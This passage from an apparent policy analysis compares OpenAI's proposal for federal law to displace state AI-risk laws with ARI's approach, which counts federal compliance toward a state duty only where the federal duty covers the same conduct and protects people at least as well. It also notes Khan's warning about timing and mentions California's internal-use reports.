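OpenAI would remove the overlap by having federal law displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the federal evaluators were ready, it would remove working state laws before anything could replace them. ARI would let compliance with federal law satisfy a state requirement only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. Developers would save less time under ARI's approach because their lawyers would have to compare the duties one by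 one. But California's reports on internal use would continue until a federal duty matched them.
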